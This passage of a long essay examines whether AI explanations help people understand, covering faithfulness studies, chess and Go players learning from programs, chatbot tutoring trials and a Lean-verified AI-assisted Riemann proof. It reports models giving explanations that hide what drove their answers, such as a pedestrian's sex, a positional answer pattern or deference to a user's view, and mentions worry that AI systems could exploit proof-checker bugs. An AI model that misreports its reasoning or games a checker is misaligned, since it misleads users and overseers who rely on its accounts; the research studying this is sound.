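Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease, and the altered question changed one or two details, such as his age. Five other language models read the explanations and predicted the tested models' answers to the altered questions. Explanations from all 18 models improved these predictions, with gains of 11 to 37 percent.

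To check whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the gain was then between 28 and 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but explanations written without any access to the model's workings still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

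Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five readers. In one question, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, and its explanation gave no sign that the sex of the pedestrians mattered. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

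People may gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. With its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, only about 5 percent of the possible gain, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The experiment was small and used an old model, but the result fits what Keil found about pedals and helicopters.

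### Training models to report what mattered

Researchers can measure whether a model mentions a factor that changed its answer, so they can also reward the model for doing so. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might say that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then add that Jordan did it *secretly*. If the model now says that Jordan wants to take the credit, its explanation must mention the secrecy to earn a reward. If its answer stays the same, the explanation must leave the secrecy out.

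In two small models, this training raised the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation mentioned from near zero to as much as 0.66. The models also did well on new sets of questions. But training on inserted words gave little or no improvement when the researchers inserted a user's opinion instead, and vice versa.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that lets another model predict its answers. In one of their examples, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and asks whether this was wrong. The prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning, but not that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it was just as deferential, but readers could see this in its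 reasoning, where it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

On one set of questions, the share of influential hints that a monitor could detect from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 percent, with few false alarms. The method worked much less well for hints that an answer was *wrong*, and it improved predictions about ordinary altered questions by only about 2 percentage points. Hase and Potts saw no sign that training on hints helped with those questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained to do well on one measure of faithfulness may not do well on others.

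This is a serious limitation for superhuman conclusions. Researchers can train a model to report a professor's opinion because they know they put it in the prompt. They may not know which factors to vary when a system reaches a conclusion by reasoning that nobody can follow.

### Why an unfaithful explanation can still be good

Someone who wants to know why p is true may not care how the system found out. Mathematicians seldom publish the wrong turns and lucky guesses that led them to a proof, and a textbook may present the steps in a different order from their discovery. A student who follows the proof can still see why the theorem is true.

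Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 describes carrying, which is not what happened inside the network. But a child who had never learned to carry could use it to see why the answer is 95 and to work out 36 + 69. She would probably learn less from a faithful account of rough totals and last digits. Likewise, GPT-4's explanation about Casablanca misleads people about GPT-4, but it is a sensible account of why bacon might be hard to find there.

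I think this defence is right but limited. For Grimm and Hills, q has to be the real reason for p, but the speaker need not have used q to reach p. But the defence doesn't help people who want to know about the system itself, as the Austrian phone customer did. It also assumes that the explanation is correct.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes doesn't show why an answer is correct. In the trigonometry problem, the model made up the cosine, so a student who trusted the calculation would have learned nothing about why the answer was 4, even if 4 had been right. Barez and colleagues note that on hard competition problems, models sometimes make a nonsensical leap and still reach the correct answer. A reader who checks only the answer may then trust the argument too.

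Asking the model to check its own work helps only a little. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate conversation to look for illogical steps in its solutions. It flagged all 13 solutions where people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 where people had not confirmed one.

The defence also fails when people can't check the conclusion independently of the explanation. Suppose a system tells a doctor that her patient has disease A and lists three symptoms that fit. The patient does have these symptoms, but the system chose A because a colleague had suggested it in a letter. If the colleague had suggested disease B, the system would have listed three symptoms that fit B. This does little harm if the doctor can order a reliable test for A. If she can't, she will probably treat the system's argument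 as a second opinion, even though the system only adopted the colleague's opinion and gave better reasons for it.

In experiments described by Barez and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then tended to choose B on new questions and wrote detailed arguments for it, even when it was wrong. On one group of tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

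When an AI system reaches a superhuman conclusion, people may trust the system because it has usually been right. That record is evidence about the process that produces its answers. If an explanation faithfully describes that process, the record gives us some reason to trust the explanation too. The network that rated asthma patients as low risk shows that this reason is not conclusive. If the explanation describes other reasoning, the record does not support it, and readers have to judge it on its merits. They can do that for a sum or a short proof. If an argument is too long or too strange for them to follow, they could ask other systems to look for mistakes, though that would not help them grasp it.

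## What people can do after an AI has explained

How well people predict what an AI system will say next shows how well they know the system. Testing what they have learned about the subject it explains requires giving them new problems to solve without the system. Much of the best evidence comes from board games. Programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, professionals study with them, and a strong program can grade every move.

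### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It has a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure that tries possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

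The researchers define a *concept* as a unit of knowledge that someone can use to solve a problem. They assume that the network represents a concept as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, we multiply each unit's activation by its weight and add the results.

To find the weights, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation from a position with others it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that scored the preferred continuation higher at every move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has three units. After one move, their activations are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. After the next move, they are 1, 4 and 3 in the preferred continuation and 6, 2 and 3 in the rejected one. Only the second unit is higher in the preferred continuation both times,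 so a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others works. When several lists of weights worked, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which usually leaves most of the weights at zero. The real lists had up to 16,384 weights.

A list found in this way might stand for an idea that every player knows, or for a quirk of one position. The researchers therefore filtered the concepts twice. First, they collected positions that showed each concept, trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Before training, this version chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. Next, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept's weights from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because using AlphaZero's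 games was not consistently more accurate. Fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts passed both filters.

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last sets and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

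| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from getting 13 of 52 puzzles right (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which provoked a black pawn into advancing one square, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The two routes lead to the same position except for the pawn, which makes this a very clean intervention. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. If the pawn had not advanced, White would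 be losing. Being able to say what would have happened without the pawn's advance distinguishes a player who has grasped the idea from one who has only memorised the bishop's detour.

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on the concept that this puzzle illustrates. The players saw only sequences of moves, with no explanation in words, and even Schut and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

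### What a comparison group would have added

The study had no control group, so the grandmasters' improvement from 25 to 47 percent could have come from learning something general, such as to look harder for strange moves, rather than from learning the concepts. To test this, four other champions could have studied equally hard puzzles from AlphaZero's games, with solutions, that were unrelated to the concepts in the final test. The same improvement in that group would have pointed to general learning. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players of this standard, who look for non-obvious moves all the time.

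Their own experiment on the weaker version of AlphaZero is a reason to take it seriously. That experiment did include a comparison group, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The versions trained on a concept's positions improved more than the comparison group on new positions for that concept, but also on random positions. The selected puzzles seem to be good chess training in general, so we can't tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the particular concepts.

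The scoring also counted the right move for the wrong reason as a success, because a player solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move. The researchers asked the players to write down their thoughts at each stage but used these comments only as illustrations. The comments could have shown whether a player who found the bishop move had also noticed the king.

I still find the result encouraging, because the players were already among the best in the world and the final puzzles were new to them and had to be solved without AlphaZero's help. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. They could then ask their own what-if questions instead of studying answers that somebody else had picked.

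### How Go players improved

Go offers much more data, but no experiment of this kind. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and within about a year anyone could download a very strong program. Shin, Kim and colleagues used one such program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with KataGo's best move. If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the player's move 52 percent, the player scores 97.

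The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. *Computers and chess masters* reports that another study put the gain at about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining the most. It also reports that Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to better teaching or bigger prizes.

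But the players may simply have memorised good moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people copied the programs' solutions and kept them, which would explain why human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) reports that professionals train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know the reasons for them.

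Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation theory in three ways. First, they looked only at moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 percent of the total, and found that these had improved too. Second, they looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody in the records has played before, so a player can't have memorised the best reply to the whole board. Play improved at this stage as well. Third, they looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, and found the same improvement.

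The last test comes closest to a what-if question. When an opponent departs from a sequence the player has memorised, the player has to work out what difference that makes. Professionals now do this better than they used to, and memorising moves would not have made them better at it.

These tests do not rule out more flexible kinds of memorising. Go programs usually show several good moves with a winning chance for each, so a player might remember the second-best move. A position can also be new as a whole but familiar in one corner. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner openings in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players have long relied on *joseki*, standard sequences that give both sides a fair result in a corner. The most popular eight-move sequence of the AI period had hardly appeared before 2017, but it soon made up 18.7 percent of all corner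 openings. The share of the four most common sequences rose from between 8 and 13 percent to 37 percent. Some good moves after move 20 may well continue a corner sequence that both players know by heart.

Choi and colleagues also found that the best players changed the most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8 percent of those that the top tenth of players started, and 52.6 percent of those that the bottom tenth started. Their explanation is that programs show which move is better but not why, so only someone who already understands a lot can see the point of the move and know how to follow it up. This agrees with what Boyd says about hearers who can fit a new fact into what they already grasp. But the records show only that top players used the new sequences more, and this may also be because they spent more hours with the programs or had better memories.

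Players also spent less time on these openings and more on the later parts of the game, which they can't prepare. If they had merely memorized more, one would expect their play to get worse as soon as they ran out of prepared moves, but it didn't.

Even so, there is plenty that the best professionals don't follow. In an interview quoted by towforce (2026), in *Article*, one of them said the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. But he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he won the second game by deliberately choosing a long standard opening that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to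 catch up. Someone who can plan like this knows something about what his opponent's advantage depends on, though Shin also knew that he needed the handicap.

I think Go players have gained some understanding from programs that explain nothing. They can handle cases they haven't studied, which is the hardest to fake of the abilities Hills lists. Game records can't show whether they could also explain their moves or find the reason for an unfamiliar one.

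### The illusion of explanatory depth

Professional players soon find out when they have misunderstood something, because they lose. People who read an explanation seldom get this kind of correction. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how far wrong people can go without it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
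2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, and rated themselves again.
4. They answered a question about each one that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.
5. They read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves once more.

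People first rated themselves quite highly. Their ratings dropped after they tried to write the explanations, and dropped again after the questions. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms, such as how a zipper holds cloth together, than for stories, procedures or facts such as a country's capital.

One reason may be that they answer an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who gets good answers from an AI system every day might likewise mistake skill at using the system for understanding its answers.

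*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. So when people fail to explain a zipper and then lower their ratings, they may just have become more modest in general, rather than found a particular gap in their knowledge.

The last step of the procedure matters most for AI explanations. After reading the expert's account, people rated their understanding as much deeper than before. They may have been right, but they did not then answer another question about the lock, so nobody knows whether they could do anything new. The reader of an AI system's explanation is in the same position, with a good account and a feeling that she follows it.

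### False confidence in science and with AI tools

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that scientists who rely on AI are vulnerable to the same illusion. A biologist with a very accurate model of a disease, for example, may think she understands the disease better than she does. Messeri and Crockett also describe two other illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also believe that a tool is neutral, although it reflects the viewpoints in its data and those of its makers.

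*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that search engines and AI systems may contribute to the illusion of understanding in the way Sloman and Rabb found with the glowing rock, especially if people think the source knows more than it does.

Messeri and Crockett's article makes an argument and reports no experiment, but Go offers a partial example of the second illusion. Professionals with access to the programs began using far fewer corner openings. Shin and colleagues found that players were also departing from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Both can be true if players combine the same few corner openings in new ways. A player might therefore feel adventurous while drawing on fewer ideas than her predecessors.

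Experts can also trust interpretability tools too quickly. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues asked data scientists to examine a model that predicted people's incomes from details such as age and education. The tools produced charts of what the model relied on. Many of the data scientists glanced at the charts, came up with a story that explained them, and judged the model by that story.

The clearest evidence that people can like an explanation more without learning more from it comes from experiments by Greta Warren and colleagues. Participants used a system that predicted whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. Some received counterfactual explanations (John would have been within the limit if he had drunk fewer units), and others received causal ones (John was over the limit because he had drunk so much). People were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted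 the system more after receiving them. But both kinds improved people's ability to predict the system's output for new drivers by about the same amount. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey to choose between them would wrongly conclude that the counterfactual explanations taught people more.

I don't think this counts against using what-if questions to test understanding. Like the lender's explanation to Nadia, the sentence about drinking fewer units gives John the answer to only one what-if question, and it adds little to what the causal sentence already suggests.

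### Learning from chatbots

Chatbots can give far longer explanations than this and answer follow-up questions. Several recent trials have measured what people can do after they lose access to the chatbot, and the results depend heavily on how people used it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a field experiment in 2025 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with only their books and notes. The chatbot group did 48 percent better on the practice problems. On an exam without the chatbot, they did 17 percent worse, although they did not think they had learned less. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which teachers had helped to write. This group did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as the students who had practised without a chatbot.

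Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar in 2026 with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while those without one averaged 67 percent. Engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the more curious ones would have done well anyway.

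In a third trial, published in 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues got the opposite result. Physics students at Harvard studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class with group exercises. They learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The teachers had designed the tutor to guide students one step at a time and had given it correct worked solutions.

These trials agree more than they appear to. Students learned more when the chatbot made them do the thinking than when it did the thinking for them, roughly as Lynch would predict. Hazlett could reply that the Harvard students still gained a lot from being told things. Either way, the successful tutor depended on teachers who already understood the subject and knew which steps were hard and which hints would help. When an AI reaches a superhuman conclusion, there may be no such teachers, and the AI would have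 to design the lessons itself.

### A test for Hills's kind of understanding

None of these studies tests everything Hills asks for. A fuller test could start from AlphaZero's bishop move. Researchers would randomly assign, say, 300 good club players to three groups. All would study the same ten positions for the same length of time. The first group would see only the best move in each position. The second would also get a one-sentence reason, for instance that the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. The third would get a full explanation from an AI system and could ask it questions. A week later, everyone would take the same test on new positions, without notes or AI.

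The first group is needed because good players can work out a lot for themselves. If they did as well as the other groups, the explanations added nothing. People in the second group, like the boy who heard that faulty wiring burned his house down, have a reason they can repeat. The longer explanation would have given people more than that only if the third group did better than the second.

The tasks would follow Hills's list. Players would read a commentary on a new position and find the one false step in it. They would write advice for someone who had not taken part, and the researchers would count how many puzzles that person could then solve. They would judge whether a queen sacrifice works in a position where the pawn has advanced, and in others where the king is exposed for a different reason. They would also explain why a given move is strong, first in a familiar position and then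 in a new one.

The sacrifice should be a mistake in half of the test positions. Suppose there are 20 positions, and giving up the queen wins in 10 and loses in the other 10. If the lesson has only made a player bolder, they will sacrifice every time and get 10 right, which is no better than chance. A player who has learned what the sacrifice depends on should do clearly better. This test would address the main doubt about the grandmasters, who never had to show that they could tell when AlphaZero's ideas don't apply.

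Asking players to predict their scores before they start would also be useful. If the third group expected to get 18 right and got 12, while the first group expected 11 and got 11, the explanation would have raised players' confidence more than their understanding.

Such a test is fairly easy to mark in chess, because a strong program can check which sacrifices work. A test about a disease would be harder to mark, since finding the right answer to each new case might require a clinical trial. If the only available answers came from the system that wrote the explanation, a high score would show that people had learned to reach the system's conclusions without its help, but those conclusions could still be wrong.

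## Mathematical proofs that are verified but not understood

In mathematics, people can be certain of an AI system's conclusion without relying on the system's record, because a separate program can check the proof. They may still not understand why the conclusion is true.

### Sixty thousand pages

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all of the function's "non-trivial zeros" lie on a single line, made up of the complex numbers whose real part is 1/2 (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). A zero is an input for which the function equals 0.

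If the zeros lie there, the number of primes always stays close to a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, or 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error at one million cannot exceed about 550. He gave a similar limit for every larger number.

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November 2026 only as code in the language Lean, with no paper to explain it. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke. The real length is 60,000 pages, and he expects that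 most of them will turn out to be unnecessary.

### What a check in Lean establishes

People and AI systems use Lean to write definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Much of the mathematics already written in Lean is in a shared library called Mathlib.

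Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that "checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof only after confirming four things.

A verified proof establishes the intended theorem only if the Lean code states that theorem correctly. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, but a different mistake might produce a statement that is true and easy to prove, and then the kernel would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these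 the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The risk of a wrong statement was lower for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted.

The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem at the end of the code has to match the statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it does.

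Finally, the kernel must not have a bug that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI systems became very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that a system might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, though he has never seen a system do so unless someone asked it to. He responded by creating a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so there is also a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share the fault. Both versions accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several other checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification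 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of them checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

So the proof is about as certain as a mathematical proof can be. But the checkers don't test whether a step is needed, and many of the steps were apparently unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems. Its more readable edition has about 300,000 lines, less than 2 percent of the original length.

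### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some people deny that code of this sort is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then learn those ideas from the proof. De Toffoli and Duede also think that proof has a special place in mathematics because it frees people from relying on testimony. Anyone with enough training can, in principle, check the argument herself.

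Relying on Lean is more like relying on a calculator. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, but nobody can work through 17 million lines of code by hand.

De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust one another about fields they don't know. McBurnett describes a more serious failure, a rival attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and that runs to 940 pages. About ninety people, with the help of AI agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo's readers could follow the argument page by page, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

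Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could work through on paper. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects the dispute that followed with Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a proof must be *surveyable*, roughly that people must be able to take it in and reproduce it. The dispute made it obvious that a proof can certify a theorem without explaining it. If we say that Appel and Haken had no proof, we need another word for what they had, because it was clearly more than a good guess.

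Certainty is also valuable in its own right. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Schoenfeld's limit on the error was one of them. Alpöge's proof made them all unconditional on the same day, without anyone having to understand it. A mathematician can use a theorem as a premise whether or not she knows why it is true. Anyone looking for a simpler proof also now knows that the statement she is trying to prove is true.

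Enayat describes a thought experiment in which Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Mathematicians would have all the certainty they wanted, but they would miss what they usually get from proofs, such as new methods, new concepts and connections to other problems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-five Fields Medal winners made a similar point in an open letter in September 2026, calling problem solving a means to the real goal of conceptual understanding.

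Much of this disagreement seems to be about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean code does not do everything mathematicians have expected of proofs, but it would be misleading to call the hypothesis open. Both sides can agree that mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but do not understand why. The code is better than PYTHIAGORA in that it contains an argument, which people can study to look for the ideas.

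### What if a theorem had been false?

It is unclear what finding those ideas would enable them to do. Someone who understands the potted plant's height can say how less water would have affected it. But the Riemann hypothesis could not have been false, and it is hard to see what it would mean for things to have been different.

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. On the standard theory, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the conditional automatically counts as true. On this theory, "if 7 had been even, 9 would have been even" and "if 7 had been even, 9 would have been odd" are both true, and neither helps anyone understand anything.

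Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley argue that some counterpossibles are informative. One of their examples is about cicadas that emerge from the ground every 13 years. Biologists have suggested that this cycle helps the cicadas because 13 is prime, so a predator that peaks every 2, 3, 4 or 6 years will rarely peak in a year when they emerge. To work out what would have happened if 13 had not been prime, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley propose changing that one fact, keeping as much of the rest of mathematics as possible, and following the consequences. The cicadas would have met their predators more often. The three philosophers think the same method can work when one mathematical fact explains another.

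This matches how people talk, but it is hard to know when to stop following the consequences. Suppose 13 had been divisible by 2. Since 12 is divisible by 2, so is 13 − 12, which is 1, and then every whole number is even. To get a sensible answer about cicadas, we have to stop that chain of reasoning somewhere, and it is fairly clear where. But in a proof about the primes themselves, two people might stop it in different places and get different answers.

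In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) tries instead to extend Woodward's theory of causal explanation to mathematics. He thinks its basic ideas, without the causal element, can still distinguish mathematical arguments that explain from those that do not. One way to apply these ideas is to change the case and keep the mathematics fixed. We can't turn 2 into a different number, but we can ask the same question about 4, and the answer is an ordinary truth.

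### The square roots of 2, 4 and 8

A number is *rational* if it is a ratio of two whole numbers. The square root of 2 is not, and the usual proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where the fraction is in lowest terms, so that no whole number above 1 divides both a and b.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even.
3. The square of an odd number is odd, so a must be even. Call it 2c.
4. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b must be even too.
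5. So 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the first step.

The same proof fails for 4, whose square root is 2 and therefore rational. If √4 = a/b, then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a². The third step would be to conclude that 4 divides a, but that does not follow, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. This counterexample, with a = 2 and b = 1, is the fraction the proof would have had to rule out.

A student who can find this break knows something she could not have learned by memorising the five lines. The third step, which looks like the dullest part of the proof, is where the argument works for 2 but fails for 4.

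We can also weaken a theorem's assumptions. The same proof shows that √n is irrational for any prime n, but n doesn't have to be prime. The proof still works for 6, because any number whose square is divisible by 6 is itself divisible by 6. It fails again for 8, since 8 divides 4² but not 4, yet √8 is irrational. So the place where a proof fails shows what that proof depends on, but the theorem may depend on less.

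A second, better proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. In a square, each prime appears an even number of times, as in 36 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b², and 2 would appear an even number of times on the left and an odd number of times on the right, which is impossible. The same argument works for √8, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 adds three 2s to the right-hand side, but not for √4, because 4 adds two and leaves the number of 2s even.

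| n | If n divides a², must n divide a? | Primes that appear an odd number of times in n | Is √n rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 4 | No, for example a = 2 | None | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | 2 and 3 | No |
| 8 | No, for example a = 4 | 2 | No |

The third column predicts the fourth in every row, and does so for all larger numbers too. A whole number has an irrational square root exactly when some prime appears an odd number of times in its factorization. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the second proof gives a deeper explanation because we can use it to answer what-if questions that we can't answer with the first.

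It also shows which *lemma*, or intermediate result, the theorem depends on. The counting works only because a number has just one factorisation into primes. If a² had two factorisations, one with an odd number of 2s and one with an even number, there would be no contradiction. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that mathematicians look for this kind of information in a good argument, as part of a "causal narrative" that shows which parts contribute most, which are surprising and which are routine. Mathematicians use it to judge whether the argument would work elsewhere and whether it would survive a small mistake.

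### Looking for the parts that matter in the Riemann proof

For the Riemann hypothesis, the counterpart of the number 4 is a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied in 1936. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but it is not a product with one factor for each prime, and they showed that some of its zeros are not on the line. So symmetry alone can't be why the hypothesis is true, and any proof of it must fail at some step when applied to their function. Someone who understood Alpöge's proof should be able to identify that step.

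People have made some progress in finding the parts that matter. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a 265-page guide that he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes, and two more familiar estimates, so a reader can see what the last part of the argument depends on. But the guide only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, so for now a reader has to rely on the Lean code for them.

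The Lean code records every dependence, so a computer can list which of its 1,484,729 relevant definitions and results use which others. Zador used this kind of information in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* to map the proof and four others. He sorted the steps into 35 fields of mathematics and found that the Riemann proof is spread over the equivalent of 12, more than any of the others. In 29 percent of the cases where one step uses another, the two belong to different fields. These numbers are rough, because Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results.

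Even a perfect map of this kind would be much like the gardener's table of plant heights. A reader could use it to find out whether any step uses another, but nobody could grasp the whole map. It would also cover only what Alpöge's proof uses. The shorter proof of the same theorems uses far less, so most of the dependences on the map are facts about one particular proof.

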